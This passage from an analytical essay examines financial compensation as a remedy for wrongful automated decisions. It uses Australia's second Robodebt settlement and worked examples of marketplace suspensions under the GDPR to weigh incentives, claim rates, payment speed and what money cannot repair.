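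A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported an allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two of the people affected sought to reopen the settlement in 2024. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called it the largest class action settlement in Australian history in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. With legal and administrative costs, the total could reach A$548.5 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

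Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People who had repaid money get A$1,750 without evidence, because the court considered it very likely that they had suffered some stress and inconvenience. People who had repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, get A$1,000 if they can show some other loss. Both sums are at the top of the ranges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). An individual assessment requires evidence but can bring much more, including up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience caused by a financial loss and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

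The choice is a sensible response to the cost of assessing each person's harm. It spares people with modest claims months of paperwork without limiting those who became seriously ill to A$1,750. One claimant objected that people in severe hardship had been least able to see a doctor or keep records at the time. The judge expected the administrators to be sensible about missing documents, but the people who were worst off are still likely to have trouble proving their claims.

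About 116,000 people registered, roughly 34 percent of those eligible. The judge acknowledged that some of the others may not have wanted to deal with another official process. Administration may cost up to A$60 million, or about A$517 for each person who registered, but the government pays this separately from the compensation fund. After A$35 million for the company that financed the lawsuit and some small deductions, the fund has about A$440 million left, an average of nearly A$3,800 for each person who registered.

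Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. Someone who received an unlawful demand in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years. The government also has to change several laws. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the payments could otherwise be taxed, or count as income and reduce a person's benefits.

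### Whether payment makes operators more careful

The best argument for compensation is that it makes operators pay for their errors. When a wrongful suspension costs a seller 600 euros, the marketplace loses only 60 euros in commission, too little for reviews of contested cases to pay for themselves. If the marketplace had to repay the seller's whole loss, each review would cost it 13.33 euros and save it at least 60 on average, so it would have a financial reason to hire reviewers. It would also have a reason to correct its rules, since a correction that prevented 600 wrongful suspensions would save it 360,000 euros.

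Compensation gives a platform the full incentive to avoid wrong decisions only if most of the people wronged get paid. If only one in three people claims, the platform expects to pay 200 euros for each loss of 600. A court would have to award each claimant 1,800 euros to make up the difference, but damages under the GDPR are meant to compensate a person's own loss, not to punish. Close to one in three eligible people registered for the second Robodebt settlement, after years of publicity and a royal commission. A suspended seller who has never heard of Article 82 is probably less likely to claim.

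If the payment is too low, a company may treat it as the price of continuing to make wrong decisions. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Suppose the marketplace owes 50 euros for each wrongful suspension and also loses 60 in commission. It then has no financial reason to spend 150 euros on preventing one, even though the seller loses 600. Paying compensation also doesn't release a company from any duty it has to provide human intervention under Article 22.

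The incentive is even weaker for public agencies, because taxpayers fund the compensation. The Robodebt judge observed that ministers and their departments had been free to take great risks while remaining "insulated and detached from the consequences". Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, welcomed the payout but told The Independent that nobody responsible for the scheme had been publicly held to account in a way that delivered justice. A larger settlement would not have changed that. An agency might take more care if compensation came out of its own operating budget, but it could then have fewer staff to handle claims.

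### What money can repair

Payment suits losses that are financial, easy to measure and over quickly. If an auction overcharges an advertiser by 300 euros, a refund of 300 euros covers the loss, and it matters little to the advertiser whether a person or a program calculates it. The same applies when a bank's software wrongly stops a transfer and the customer has to pay a late fee. If a seller with a steady income loses three days of sales, the payment can be based on past sales figures, but a new seller with no history would be harder to compensate accurately.

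Compensation is also useful where no one could have intervened and the harm can't be undone. A pedestrian injured because a car braked too late needs money for treatment and lost earnings. Product liability or a no-fault fund can provide that money, whereas a human review of the braking decision would not. But compensation doesn't make the car safer for other pedestrians unless the manufacturer also corrects the fault.

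Money is a poor remedy when one loss leads to another. Carr describes people in Michigan who lost their homes, went bankrupt or had their cars repossessed, and who were still failing credit checks years later. People who get a refund still can't reclaim a house that now belongs to someone else. Robodebt's second settlement includes payments to people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, where an unlawful debt had contributed to the death. The judge said "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering the scheme had caused.

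Speed can matter more than the amount. A claimant who gets 500 euros three days after losing a benefit may be able to pay the rent, but 5,000 euros three years later is too late to prevent an eviction. An operator that needs weeks to investigate could make a small advance payment to people who risk losing their home or going without medicine, and settle the rest afterwards. Some advances would go to people whose claims later fail, but if an eviction would cost the person 10,000 euros, a 500-euro advance is worth paying even when only one in ten prevents an eviction.
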